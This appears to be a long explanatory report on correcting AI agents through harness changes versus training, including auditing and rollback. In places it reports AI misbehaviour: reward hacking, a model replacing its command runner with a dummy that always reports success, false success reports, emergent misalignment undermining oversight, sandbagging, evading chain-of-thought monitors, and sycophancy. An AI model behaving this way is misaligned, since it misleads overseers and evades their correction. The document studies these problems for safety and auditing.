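After training, Ye and colleagues removed both the reviewer and the improved harness. The untrained model had averaged 23.3% success across three kinds of task with the minimal harness and 41.7% with the improved one. The trained model reached 44.3% with the minimal harness. Its gain of 21 points is far too large to be chance, but its lead of 2.6 points over the untrained model with the improved harness could be. These averages come from single runs of 100 spreadsheet tasks, 56 groups of phone-app tasks and 100 chemistry tasks, and if the runs are independent, the standard error of the lead is about 4.5 points. The trained model also used 27%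 to 87% fewer input tokens than the untrained model with the improved harness, so extra computation doesn't explain why it did as well. Ye and colleagues give no result for the trained model with the improved harness, so it is unclear whether the gains from training and from the harness would add together.

The results differed by task. In chemistry, where the agent must work out which ingredients produce a given molecule, the improved harness raised success from 12% to 38%, but training reached only 30%. The chemistry harness supplied facts about reactions and a program for checking chemical notation, while the spreadsheet and phone-app harnesses mostly enforced working habits. A single adapter trained on all three kinds of task averaged 35.8%, compared with 44.3% for three separate adapters.

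Ye and colleagues also used the chemistry tasks to compare sources of training runs. All the students below took the test in the minimal harness:

| Runs used for training | Success during collection | Student's success on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12% |
| Stronger model, minimal harness | 52.0% | 12% |
| Stronger model, improved harness | 62.0% | 3% |
| Student, improved harness | 39.4% | 12% |
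| Student, reviewer without guidance | 44.2% | 11% |
| Student, reviewer with the correct answers | 98.6% | 15% |
| Student, reviewer with harness guidance | 59.4% | 30% |

With 100 test tasks, the differences between 11%, 12% and 15% are too small to interpret, but 30% is clearly higher. A high success rate during collection doesn't make runs good to learn from. A reviewer that knew the answers produced nearly perfect runs, but the student learned almost nothing from them that it could use on new molecules. The student that imitated the stronger model in the improved harness did worst because it kept calling tools that no longer existed, often until it ran out of turns.

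Training on the student's own runs under the improved harness failed here, although Tian and colleagues succeeded with a similar method. There are two likely reasons for the difference. The training here used all 500 runs, including the failures, while Tian and colleagues kept only the best ones. Part of the chemistry harness's benefit also came from special tools. Nobody has tested which reason matters more.

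Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, found that training a model to imitate an expert can undo part of the gain from a harness fix. Revising the harness for Qwen3-Coder-30B raised the model's average success rate on seven workplace tasks, such as payroll audits and budget approvals, from 29.2% to 78.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 93.6% with the same harness, so they trained Qwen on Gemini's successful runs, mixed with Qwen's own. Qwen's average success rate then fell to 63.1%, and it did worse on all seven tasks, by 4 to 30 points.

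The same recipe under the original harness raised Qwen's success rate from 29.2% to 35.5%, so imitation was not harmful in itself. In a smaller test on website tasks, imitation also lowered the success rate of another student model, Gemma 4 26B. The revised harness had brought it to 55.6%, and it fell to 41.1% after imitation.

Yu and colleagues argue that the harness suited the way Qwen planned its work, and that training replaced that way of planning with one Qwen couldn't carry out. In one payroll task, the harness included an instruction to verify the output once before saving. The untrained model did so and finished in 14 to 20 steps. The trained model wrote the correct output, looked at the same file 29 times, and had still not finished after 78 steps. Training an agent to check its work may teach it to check without teaching it when to stop.

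Changed planning explains only part of the fall, however. Planning faults rose from 1.1% to 14.6% of failed runs, according to a language model that classified the failures. If about 37% of runs failed after training, as the average success rate suggests, planning faults caused only about 5% of all runs to fail, while success fell by 15 points. Yu and colleagues say that imitation passed on the expert's knowledge, and the trained model did use the harness's calculation recipe in 76% of runs, up from 31%. But by the same rough arithmetic, missing knowledge caused about 16% of all runs to fail after training, up from about 10% before, because failures became more common even though the share due to missing knowledge fell slightly.

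The remedy was to take Qwen's own failed runs, find the turn where each went wrong, and have the expert rewrite only that turn. After Qwen was trained on about 400 of these corrections and some of its own successful runs, its average success rate was 79.7%. The gain of 1.7 points may be chance, since the standard errors are about 1 point before training and 0.7 after. The more important result is that the method clearly avoided the 15-point loss.

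In both studies, the best results came from correcting the student's own runs instead of replacing them with an expert's. The company in the coding example can do this with its 80 flagged runs by keeping each one up to the false claim, replacing the claim with a call to run the tests, and letting the agent continue from there.

### When the tools change

A trained correction also has to hold when the software around the model changes. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ALFWorld, a text simulation of household jobs such as putting a plate on a table. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, under three harnesses. The minimal harness described each tool in one line. The middle one also listed the tools the agent could use at each step. The rich one added full descriptions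 of the tools and a note of what the agent was carrying.

After training, the researchers merged the 13 tools into 5 with new names, without changing what the agent could do. To walk to a shelf, the agent now had to call a tool named ReceptacleControl with the action "navigate_to" instead of calling Go. The researchers updated the tool descriptions to match, so the agent had the information it needed to use the new tools.

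With the new tools, the 7B model trained under the minimal harness with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, succeeded in 2.7% of tasks. The untrained model succeeded in 13.5%, so training had lowered the success rate on this test. With GiGPO, which credits individual steps more precisely, success fell by 47.8 points under the minimal harness, 45.2 under the middle one and 17.3 (from 86.9% to 69.6%) under the rich one.

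Under the minimal harness, 81.2% of the GiGPO-trained model's tool calls were invalid, often because the model invented names, such as GoToLocation, that belonged to neither set of tools. Under the middle harness, 75.1% were invalid, even though that harness listed the usable tools at every step. Training had apparently made the model worse at following the context it was given. Renaming tools without merging them did much less damage.

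The rich harness relied on information from the simulator that a real deployment might not have. Kim, Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in a check on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Under the less informative harness, a GiGPO-trained agent's success rate fell from 54.7% to 33.5% when the tools changed.

If the company in the coding example replaced its test runner, a small edit would make the finish check recognise the new logs. A model trained to run tests might still call the old runner, or run no test at all, and fixing that could take another round of training.

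The order of the two changes mattered too. When Kim, Choi and colleagues trained the 7B model with GRPO under the minimal harness and added the rich one afterwards, it scored 22.5 points lower than a model trained with the rich harness from the start. For the 3B model with GiGPO, a short period of extra training under the rich harness raised success from 67.6% to 75.9%, still 6.2 points below training with that harness from the start. These findings are compatible with those of Ye and colleagues, who removed the improved harness after training, because their student had acted in the minimal harness throughout, while the guidance went to the reviewer. Both results favour training the model in the harness it will later use.

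### Whether harness fixes carry over to new tasks

Comparing harness fixes with training is fair only if both are tested on equally new tasks. *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026) distinguishes three levels of test: the tasks used to revise the harness, unseen tasks from the same dataset, and tasks from other sources with no further changes to the harness. Nearly all the training results above, and most of the harness results, reach only the second level.

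*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) is the most careful test of harness revision at that level. In each of 27 runs, a model wrote a complete harness for the ARC-AGI-3 games, played five development games with it, and then revised the code twice after reading the records of play. Lehmann and Vahdati tested all three versions on those five games and twenty others, for a total of 2,025 evaluations. Scores range from 0 to 100. Agents earn credit for completed levels, but less if they use more actions than people need.

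After two revisions, the average score had risen by 8.42 points on the development games, which had prompted the revisions, but by only 2.80 on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may have had a useful general benefit or none. The held-out score rose in 15 runs and fell in 12. The gap between the two gains is better established, at 5.62 points with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77, so judging the revisions by the development games alone would have overstated their benefit.

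Results varied widely between runs. In one run, a revision that improved the agent's memory and its budget of actions raised the held-out score from 29.24 to 53.56 at about the same cost. In another, revisions cut the cost from $31.39 to $7.18 per game, but the score fell from 43.95 to 21.99. Some of the variation is noise, since scores from ten evaluations of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of about 4 points.

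Part of the problem was that the models always changed the harness, even though they were free to keep the old one. Each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines. When Lehmann and Vahdati instead picked whichever of the three versions scored best on the development games, the held-out gain rose to 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68), and the number of runs that got worse fell from 12 to 5. They devised this rule after seeing the held-out results, so it still needs a fresh test, but the result supports using an admission gate.

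These results apply to models that rewrite whole programs after five games. A short check that an engineer adds for a known failure has less room to overfit, though the study doesn't test such fixes. Harnesses that people helped to design score 100 on the same public games with some of the same models, so the study doesn't establish a limit on what harnesses can achieve.

Wang and colleagues found no average gain from revised harnesses on held-out command-line tasks. They also let the revision process see test results, and the revised harness then solved 69.7% of tasks on a single attempt, against 67.6% for the starting harness. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts passed, harness revision reached 79.0%, still below the 82.0% from five attempts with the unchanged harness. The large improvement Wang and colleagues found on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't conflict with Lehmann and Vahdati's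 small one, because the edits in Wang's study only had to work on the game being played.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) splits the gain from a revised harness into overfitting, extra computation, and a remainder, which is an upper bound on real general improvement. In many settings, overfitting or extra computation accounts for a large share of the gain. According to the paper, results on held-out tasks alone don't establish whether a harness is useful in practice. A harness that makes more attempts will usually score higher on new tasks too, even if its correction is no better.

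### Whether weights generalise better

This evidence does not support a general claim that trained corrections carry over to new tasks better than harness fixes. In the closest direct comparison, by Tian and colleagues, the harness and the adapter gave nearly equal gains on held-out travel tasks. Training started from runs that the revised harness had produced, so the success of the training partly depends on the harness search. The studies that found weak transfer for harness fixes did not train anything on the same failures.

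The claim is much better supported if it means that a correction should still work without the harness fix. A developer might want this because the same model serves many products, or because long instructions are expensive to repeat in every run. The model must then be able to carry out the correction with the tools and information it will still have. Even so, the correction may break when those tools change.

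Correcting the harness has the advantage when an agent switches to a different model, because a trained correction stays in the old model's weights. Yu and colleagues revised their harness for Qwen, and the revised harness also raised Gemini's average success from 84.4% to 93.6%.

Almost all of this evidence concerns how well agents complete tasks, and correcting misconduct may work differently. In the travel-planning data, the closest measure of false reporting is the share of runs with largely unsupported claims. Under the original harness, the 9B adapter raised the held-out score by 0.131, but the share of such runs also rose, from 6.2% to 10.1%. That rise could be chance, and the training was not meant to reduce false claims, because Tian and colleagues selected runs by plan score. Even so, the result means that better work can't be taken as evidence of more honest reports. The misconduct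 experiments by Chen and colleagues are more relevant, but they did not include a comparison with harness fixes.

Checking habits do seem to train in, though not completely. Ye and colleagues looked at 28 habits that the untrained model had shown on certain tasks only with the improved harness. After training, the model still showed them on those tasks 82.3% of the time on average without that harness. It validated its final answer in 45 of 47 chemistry tasks, but read back its changes in only 6 of 12 phone-app tasks. At the average rate, a coding agent trained to run tests before reporting would still skip them in nearly one in five of the runs where it now depends on the finish check. That may be good enough for a habit that improves quality, but not for a rule against false reports, so the company should leave the check in place after training.

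It should also run the four combinations, score each by its rate of false reports, and include reports that the finish check doesn't cover, such as claims of having deployed the code.

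## What an auditor loses when judge scores become weight changes

A harness fix and a training run can start from the same sentence of criticism. In the invented coding example, the judge might write, "The report says all tests passed, but the agent never ran them." A developer who adds the finish check can store this sentence with the check. A year later, an auditor can look up the run, compare the criticism with the trajectory and decide whether the edit was justified. If the company trains the agent instead, the training program uses a score instead of the sentence, and nobody can later find that score in the weights.

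### From a criticism to a score

The judge might give this run a score of 0.2 and give the same score to a run in which the agent deleted a file without permission. The two runs need different corrections, but the training program receives the same number for both. Often several judges score each run, say for correctness, style and safety, and the program adds up their scores. The total doesn't show which judge gave a low score, so an auditor who suspects one of them needs the separate scores.

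An agent can also earn a high score for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin. Its training scores could not show this mistake.

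### From a score to an advantage

GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Kim, Choi and colleagues used in their household simulation, doesn't use the score directly. The model attempts the same task several times, and the program compares the scores within that group. Each answer gets an *advantage*:

A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the answer more probable in future and a negative one makes it less probable. Suppose four answers are equally correct, but the judge likes a phrase that appears in only one of them and scores them 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. The mean is 0.925 and the standard deviation is 0.0433, so the advantages are

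(0.9 − 0.925) / 0.0433 = −0.58, three times

(1.0 − 0.925) / 0.0433 = +1.73

The division makes a small preference as influential as a large one:

| Group of four answers | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All correct, one has the phrase | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| One correct, three wrong | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| Two correct, one of these has the phrase | 0, 0, 0.9, 1.0 | −1.00, −1.00, +0.89, +1.10 |
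| All correct, none has the phrase | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The first two rows are identical, so training pushes the model towards the phrase as strongly as it would towards the only correct answer. A preference worth 0.01 instead of 0.1 would have the same effect. In the third row, where the answers also differ in correctness, the phrase makes a difference of only 0.21. The bias therefore has the most influence on tasks the model already solves, which become more common as training succeeds.

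Developers can reduce the problem by skipping the division, which would make the advantages in the first row −0.025 and +0.075, about a twenty-third of the size. They could also treat scores as equal when they differ by no more than the judge's scores typically vary when it rescores the same output. But someone has to suspect a bias first, and a log that contains only advantages would show nothing unusual.

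### From an advantage to the weights

The training program next computes, for every trainable weight, how a slight change would affect the probability of each answer. This list of effects is the *gradient*. The program multiplies each answer's gradient by its advantage and adds the results:

change in θ ∝ Σ A × ∇ log p(answer | task; θ)

In the basic method, every word of the fourth answer gets the same advantage of +1.73, because the calculation doesn't identify the phrase that the judge liked. The four advantages add up to zero, so the effects of wording that all the answers share roughly cancel. The effects of the phrase, and of any accidental wording that only the fourth answer contains, don't cancel. Over many groups, the effects of accidental wording average out, while a phrase that the judge consistently prefers becomes more probable each time.

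The program then adds up the changes from many tasks and applies the sum to the weights. An auditor can't tell from the sum alone what each task contributed, and thousands more updates follow. Each update is computed from weights that earlier updates have already altered, so no fixed portion of the final weights can be attributed to one judged run. The change also isn't confined to the judged task, because the model uses the same weights for every other answer it gives.

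### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a biased reward whose effects reached the public. In November, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked that the check include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

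The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found it concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its written instruction to be playful and to "undercut pretension" explained some of the whimsy, but the habit had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training.

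OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined, which nobody had intended. OpenAI doesn't say whether the training normalised scores within groups. If it did, even a slight preference could have had a large effect wherever the answers were otherwise equally good.

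The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but the habit spread to responses without it. OpenAI found that creature words increased by nearly the same proportion over the course of training with and without the instruction. OpenAI trains models partly on text that earlier models wrote, which probably made the problem worse. It searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar habits, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

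Each step of the diagnosis depended on a record that a developer could easily have discarded:

| Finding | Record it needed |
|---|---|
| One personality produced most of the mentions | Responses labelled with the personality in use |
| One reward favoured creature words | Training outputs grouped by task, with a separate score from each reward or the means to recompute it |
| The habit spread beyond the personality | Samples from successive stages of training, with and without the instruction |
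| Later models could pick it up from earlier ones | The fine-tuning data, in searchable form |

If OpenAI had kept only the total reward for each output, its researchers could have learned that outputs mentioning goblins scored well, but not which reward was responsible. The evidence is still indirect, since OpenAI reports no run in which it removed only this reward. But it is persuasive, because the reward favoured the words and they became more common where it applied.

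OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had the personality. OpenAI had found the cause but still needed a harness fix for the model it was about to release, so it added an instruction to Codex to suppress the words.

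The case was also easier than most, because anyone can count uses of the word "goblin". If a judge had slightly preferred confident reports over honest ones, the company would have had to recognise the effect before it could search for it.

### Misalignment from reward hacking

Training on a faulty score can also change a model's behavior outside the task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, describes such a case. The researchers trained models on coding tasks that could be passed by cheating, and told the models about the cheats in the prompt or through synthetic documents. In unrelated tests, the models that learned to cheat reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and tried to undermine oversight. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct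 *emergent misalignment*.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes how a model that earns rewards through one shortcut may learn a more general habit of pursuing whatever the evaluator rewards. How reliably this happens is disputed.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. All four learned to use the cheats when the prompt described them, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. The worst results in the main experiments came from a small model, Olmo 7B, after training on synthetic documents about the cheats. In one run its overall misalignment score was 12.8%, largely because in one test it invented a regulatory offence by a colleague 65% of the time to gain influence for itself. The comparison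 with the control model was unclear, because the control had no chance to cheat but also drifted towards misconduct.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it with GRPO for only 24 steps on 103 altered problems based on ImpossibleBench, the benchmark whose tests contradict the specification. The runs that learned to cheat ended up cheating almost every time, and their misalignment scores rose as they learned. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no such rise.

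In some runs, Jose and Stastny added a sentence to the training prompt telling the model that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. These models also learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never done so. The scores from training would show successful cheating in both sets of runs, so an auditor would also need the prompts to tell which model had become more dangerous. The effect may depend on the model, since Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in theirs.

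Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same view of cheating before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents. Its answers then described reward hacking more favourably in every test, including under hostile questioning. After it learned to cheat, however, it was *more* misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents, with runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, against 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated attitude is therefore poor evidence of how later training will change it.

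Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found almost no broad misconduct in models that had learned to cheat. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wide range of coding tasks that the models could cheat on, and left them to discover the cheats themselves. GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more often on new tasks, but they scored about zero for misconduct on the six tests from Anthropic's study, apart from one that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed even before training. Supervised fine-tuning could make both models broadly misaligned, so they weren't immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition, but say that longer or better-tuned training might have given a different result.

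These studies differ in the models, the tasks and the way the models found out about the cheats, so it isn't clear which difference matters. A developer who discovers a faulty judge after training would have to test that model further to learn whether the damage spread beyond the judged tasks.

### Why clean test results may mislead

Standard tests may miss damage from a weight change. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code examples and ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions at most 2.1% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When asked to answer as a Python string, which resembles the code in the training data, it gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time, even though insecure code made up only 20% of the data.

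The same pattern appeared when researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code first and harmless conversations afterwards. After 10,000 harmless examples, the models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt looked like code. A company that finds a bad correction might respond in a similar way, by training the model again on good behaviour and repeating the test that exposed the fault. The second training often removes the misconduct in ordinary use, but passing the repeated test can make it seem that all the misconduct is gone.

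Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. In these fine-tuning experiments, a prompt resembling the inoculation sentence could bring the misconduct back, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when the model trained on its own outputs or when the data included its reasoning. Both are typical of reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuning results may overstate the danger there.

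An auditor who has the training data knows which cues to try. In another of their experiments, the harmful training examples were recipes with poisonous ingredients, all for fish dishes. After training on these, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from someone bored on a fishing trip and to none from someone bored on a road trip. An auditor who hadn't seen the recipes would have little reason to test prompts related to fish.

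Storing the data also makes it possible to remove the bad examples before the next training run. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that cheating in the fine-tuning data led to severe cheating during later reinforcement learning, even in weak models, and that this behavior carried over to new kinds of task. The paper recommends filtering the data beforehand where possible.

### Auditing the finished model

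Without the training records, an auditor has to work from the model itself. One method compares the model's *activations*, the internal values it computes while processing text, before and after training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a language model inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data much more accurately by making this comparison than by asking questions. The method needs a checkpoint from before training. It may also work best after narrow fine-tuning, which changes only a small and recognisable part of what the model computes.

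Researchers test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test at Anthropic, in which the model had learned to exploit biases in the models that scored it and to hide this. Three of four human teams discovered the objective. The test resembles the problem of a biased judge, but four teams and one model are too small a sample to show much about the general success rate.

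AuditBench provides 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, or hardcoding the expected answers to impossible coding problems. The models were also trained not to confess. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each one and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the auditor could do | Success rate |
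|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Also read results from Petri, the automated audit tool | 30.9% |
| Also alter activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Also start the model's replies for it, with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Also have it write the user's next message, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Also have it continue plain text, with many varied prompts | 58.0% |

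In the last three rows, a helper model wrote the varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own, the same techniques did no better than conversation. Extra tools could even do harm. For example, models altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

How a target was trained mattered as much as which tool the investigator used. Averaged over all tools, the investigator found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group, targets trained on documents describing the behaviour. It found 22.2% in the hardest group, targets trained on example conversations and then explicitly penalised for confessing.

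Interpretability tools, which are meant to explain a model's internal activations, gave mixed results. In one group of targets, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into components that people can often name, raised detection of a hidden hostility to AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8. Two tools that only varied the prompts reached 15 of 16. With the model that hardcoded test answers, the autoencoder correctly pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

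These rates don't transfer directly to a model trained on judge scores, because none of the behaviours came from reinforcement learning. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a fault which emerges more diffusely may be harder to find. A real auditor also can't submit ten guesses and count only the best. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might do considerably better.

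*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer method that worked on all seven of the AuditBench models it was applied to. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept those that showed the planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. That screen is reasonable for checking whether a method works at all, but it would exclude an agent that makes a false report in 8% of its runs, which is the kind of fault the company in the coding example has to find.

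### Keeping the chain of thought out of the score

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this *chain of thought* can include the reason for an action, which a score leaves out. For example, an agent may write that it has no time to run the tests and will report success anyway. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) found that a monitor was much better at catching reward hacking when it could read this reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs.

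The same evidence is risky to use in training. If the judge lowers the score whenever the agent writes down a plan to cheat, the agent can raise its score by not writing the plan down. It may still cheat, and the auditor then has less to read. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore try to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders whose scores are used in training, but both companies have exposed it to graders by mistake.

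Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such incidents. In the largest, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward calculation, and it went unnoticed through the training of Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos. OpenAI found its own mistakes by building a system to detect them and scanning its past training runs. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

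OpenAI concluded that this had probably done little harm. The grader's scores were about the same with and without access to the reasoning, and a measure of how well monitors could use the reasoning stayed fairly constant. For a smaller case, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training without the error and found no difference in that measure. Repeating the training this way is the most direct way to find out what an error did, but OpenAI didn't do it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

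In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agrees, and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the added concern. The remaining concern is about rare events. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and the grader marked it down each time, training could teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing the average measurements. This would affect about 15 trajectories in a million. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic mistake, so the scenario is somewhat less worrying than it suggests. Still, a large company may run enough reinforcement learning for even this small share to matter. Redwood Research puts the chance that the accidental grading suppressed such evidence at about 3%.

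Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it informative. According to the review, rewards for outputs can also change the reasoning, and models trained on text from earlier models may inherit habits of uninformative reasoning. Golechha and colleagues saw models work towards an honest solution in their reasoning and then cheat in the answer. This happened more often when training included a strong penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour.

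OpenAI's results on chain-of-thought monitoring have become less reassuring. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make the reasoning meaningfully less useful to monitors. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the models' lack of control over their reasoning as a safeguard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to evade detection, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tasks.

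Most of the evidence for evasion comes from tests that encouraged it. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as reporting a decline on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests too, so instructions to hide don't fully explain the problem. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that don't rely on the chain of thought.

The cause of the decline is unknown. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of their work without producing text. Several safety researchers told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

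For the company in the coding example, the practical rule is to score the agent's reports against its actions and reserve the reasoning for the monitor and the auditor, since the actions are enough to reveal the false claim.

### The same loss in a harness

A reader of a harness edit may be just as unable to tell why someone made it. For example, anyone who reads the creature instruction in Codex can see what it forbids, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it. But if OpenAI had kept only that instruction not to mention goblins, an auditor could not have learned from it that the Nerdy reward was the cause.

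A biased judge can also shape a whole series of harness edits. Suppose it gives long reports higher scores, and an automatic search keeps whichever edits raise those scores. One edit might tell the agent to describe every step it took. A reviewer would probably approve this sensible instruction. The bias would appear only in the judge's scores and in the record of shorter, equally accurate alternatives that the search rejected. The suspected tampering in self-revised harnesses also showed that code can be readable without being self-explanatory.

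Still, an auditor who lacks the reasons for a correction is better off if it was made in the harness. The auditor can read the instruction, remove it, run the same tasks again and measure the difference. After training, an auditor without records has no instruction to remove and may not know what to look for. The company should therefore keep the judge's written criticisms, the judge's instructions and version, the separate scores and the trajectories whichever correction it chooses, but these records matter most if it trains the agent.

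## Undoing a correction

A correction sometimes proves harmful after its release. To reverse it, someone has to notice the harm, find the change responsible, withdraw it, check that the old behaviour is back, and deal with whatever the change left behind. A harness fix is usually easy to withdraw, but that helps with only one of these steps.

Suppose the company with the coding agent has trained its model three times. In March it trained the model to run tests before reporting, in April to ask before deleting files, and in May to write shorter reports. In June it discovers that the March training has made the agent run the full test suite after every small edit, and that the suite overwrites a database other teams use. Noticing this is equally hard wherever the March correction is, because users see only what the agent does. The remaining steps differ:

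| Step | Revert a harness edit | Detach an adapter | Remove training merged into the weights | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Remove lines and rerun the tasks | Detach it and rerun the tasks | Compare checkpoints and search the training records | Find the last checkpoint without the fault |
| Withdraw it | Restore the old text | Stop loading the adapter | No reliable way after further training | Load the old weights |
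| Check the result | Compare the files, then test | Compare the files, then test | Test as for a new model | Compare the files, then test |
| Deal with the rest | Memory, past actions, later edits | The same, and adapters trained on top | The same, and later training | The same, and the loss of later improvements |

### Taking one correction out of the weights

Let θ₀ be the February weights and δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ the changes made by the three rounds of training. The June model is then

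θ₃ = θ₀ + δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃

Loading the February checkpoint restores θ₀ exactly, but it also removes the April and May corrections. If the company saved a checkpoint after each round, it can calculate δ₁ and subtract it, which leaves θ₀ + δ₂ + δ₃. But the April training produced δ₂ for a model that already contained δ₁, and δ₂ may have a different effect without it. Nobody has run this combination of weights, so the company would have to test it as it would a new model.

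The company could also start again from the February model and repeat only the April and May training. But the March model starts the full test suite after every edit, so if the training data include its runs, imitating them would teach the habit again. The company would have to filter the data, pay for both rounds again and repeat the tests.

Detaching a separate adapter avoids most of this if the March correction is the only adapter. If the company trained an April adapter with the March one attached, removing the March adapter again leaves a combination that nobody has tested. Developers may also merge an adapter into the main weights to make the model run faster. They can reverse the merge, apart from rounding errors, by subtracting the adapter's product BA, but only if they kept the adapter file and have not trained the model since.

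Further training, for instance on runs in which the agent starts only the relevant tests, may remove the bad habit, but it adds a fourth change, δ₄, and leaves δ₁ in place. The company can confirm a true reversal by checking that the weights match the old file, but after further training it can only test the behaviour in a sample of situations. Those tests may miss misconduct that survives, as in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. The company should therefore record the extra training as a new correction, with its own reasons and tests.

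The same applies to an instruction that suppresses a trained habit. OpenAI's instruction against goblins didn't undo the effects of the faulty reward, which persisted in GPT-5.5.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company restored an earlier version of a model that millions of people were using. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that this behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

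Changing the prompt reduced the harm quickly, but it was a new correction. Willison (2025) linked to a comparison of the old and new prompts, which a user had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. An OpenAI employee said at the time that it had caused unintended effects and that the company had "found an antidote".

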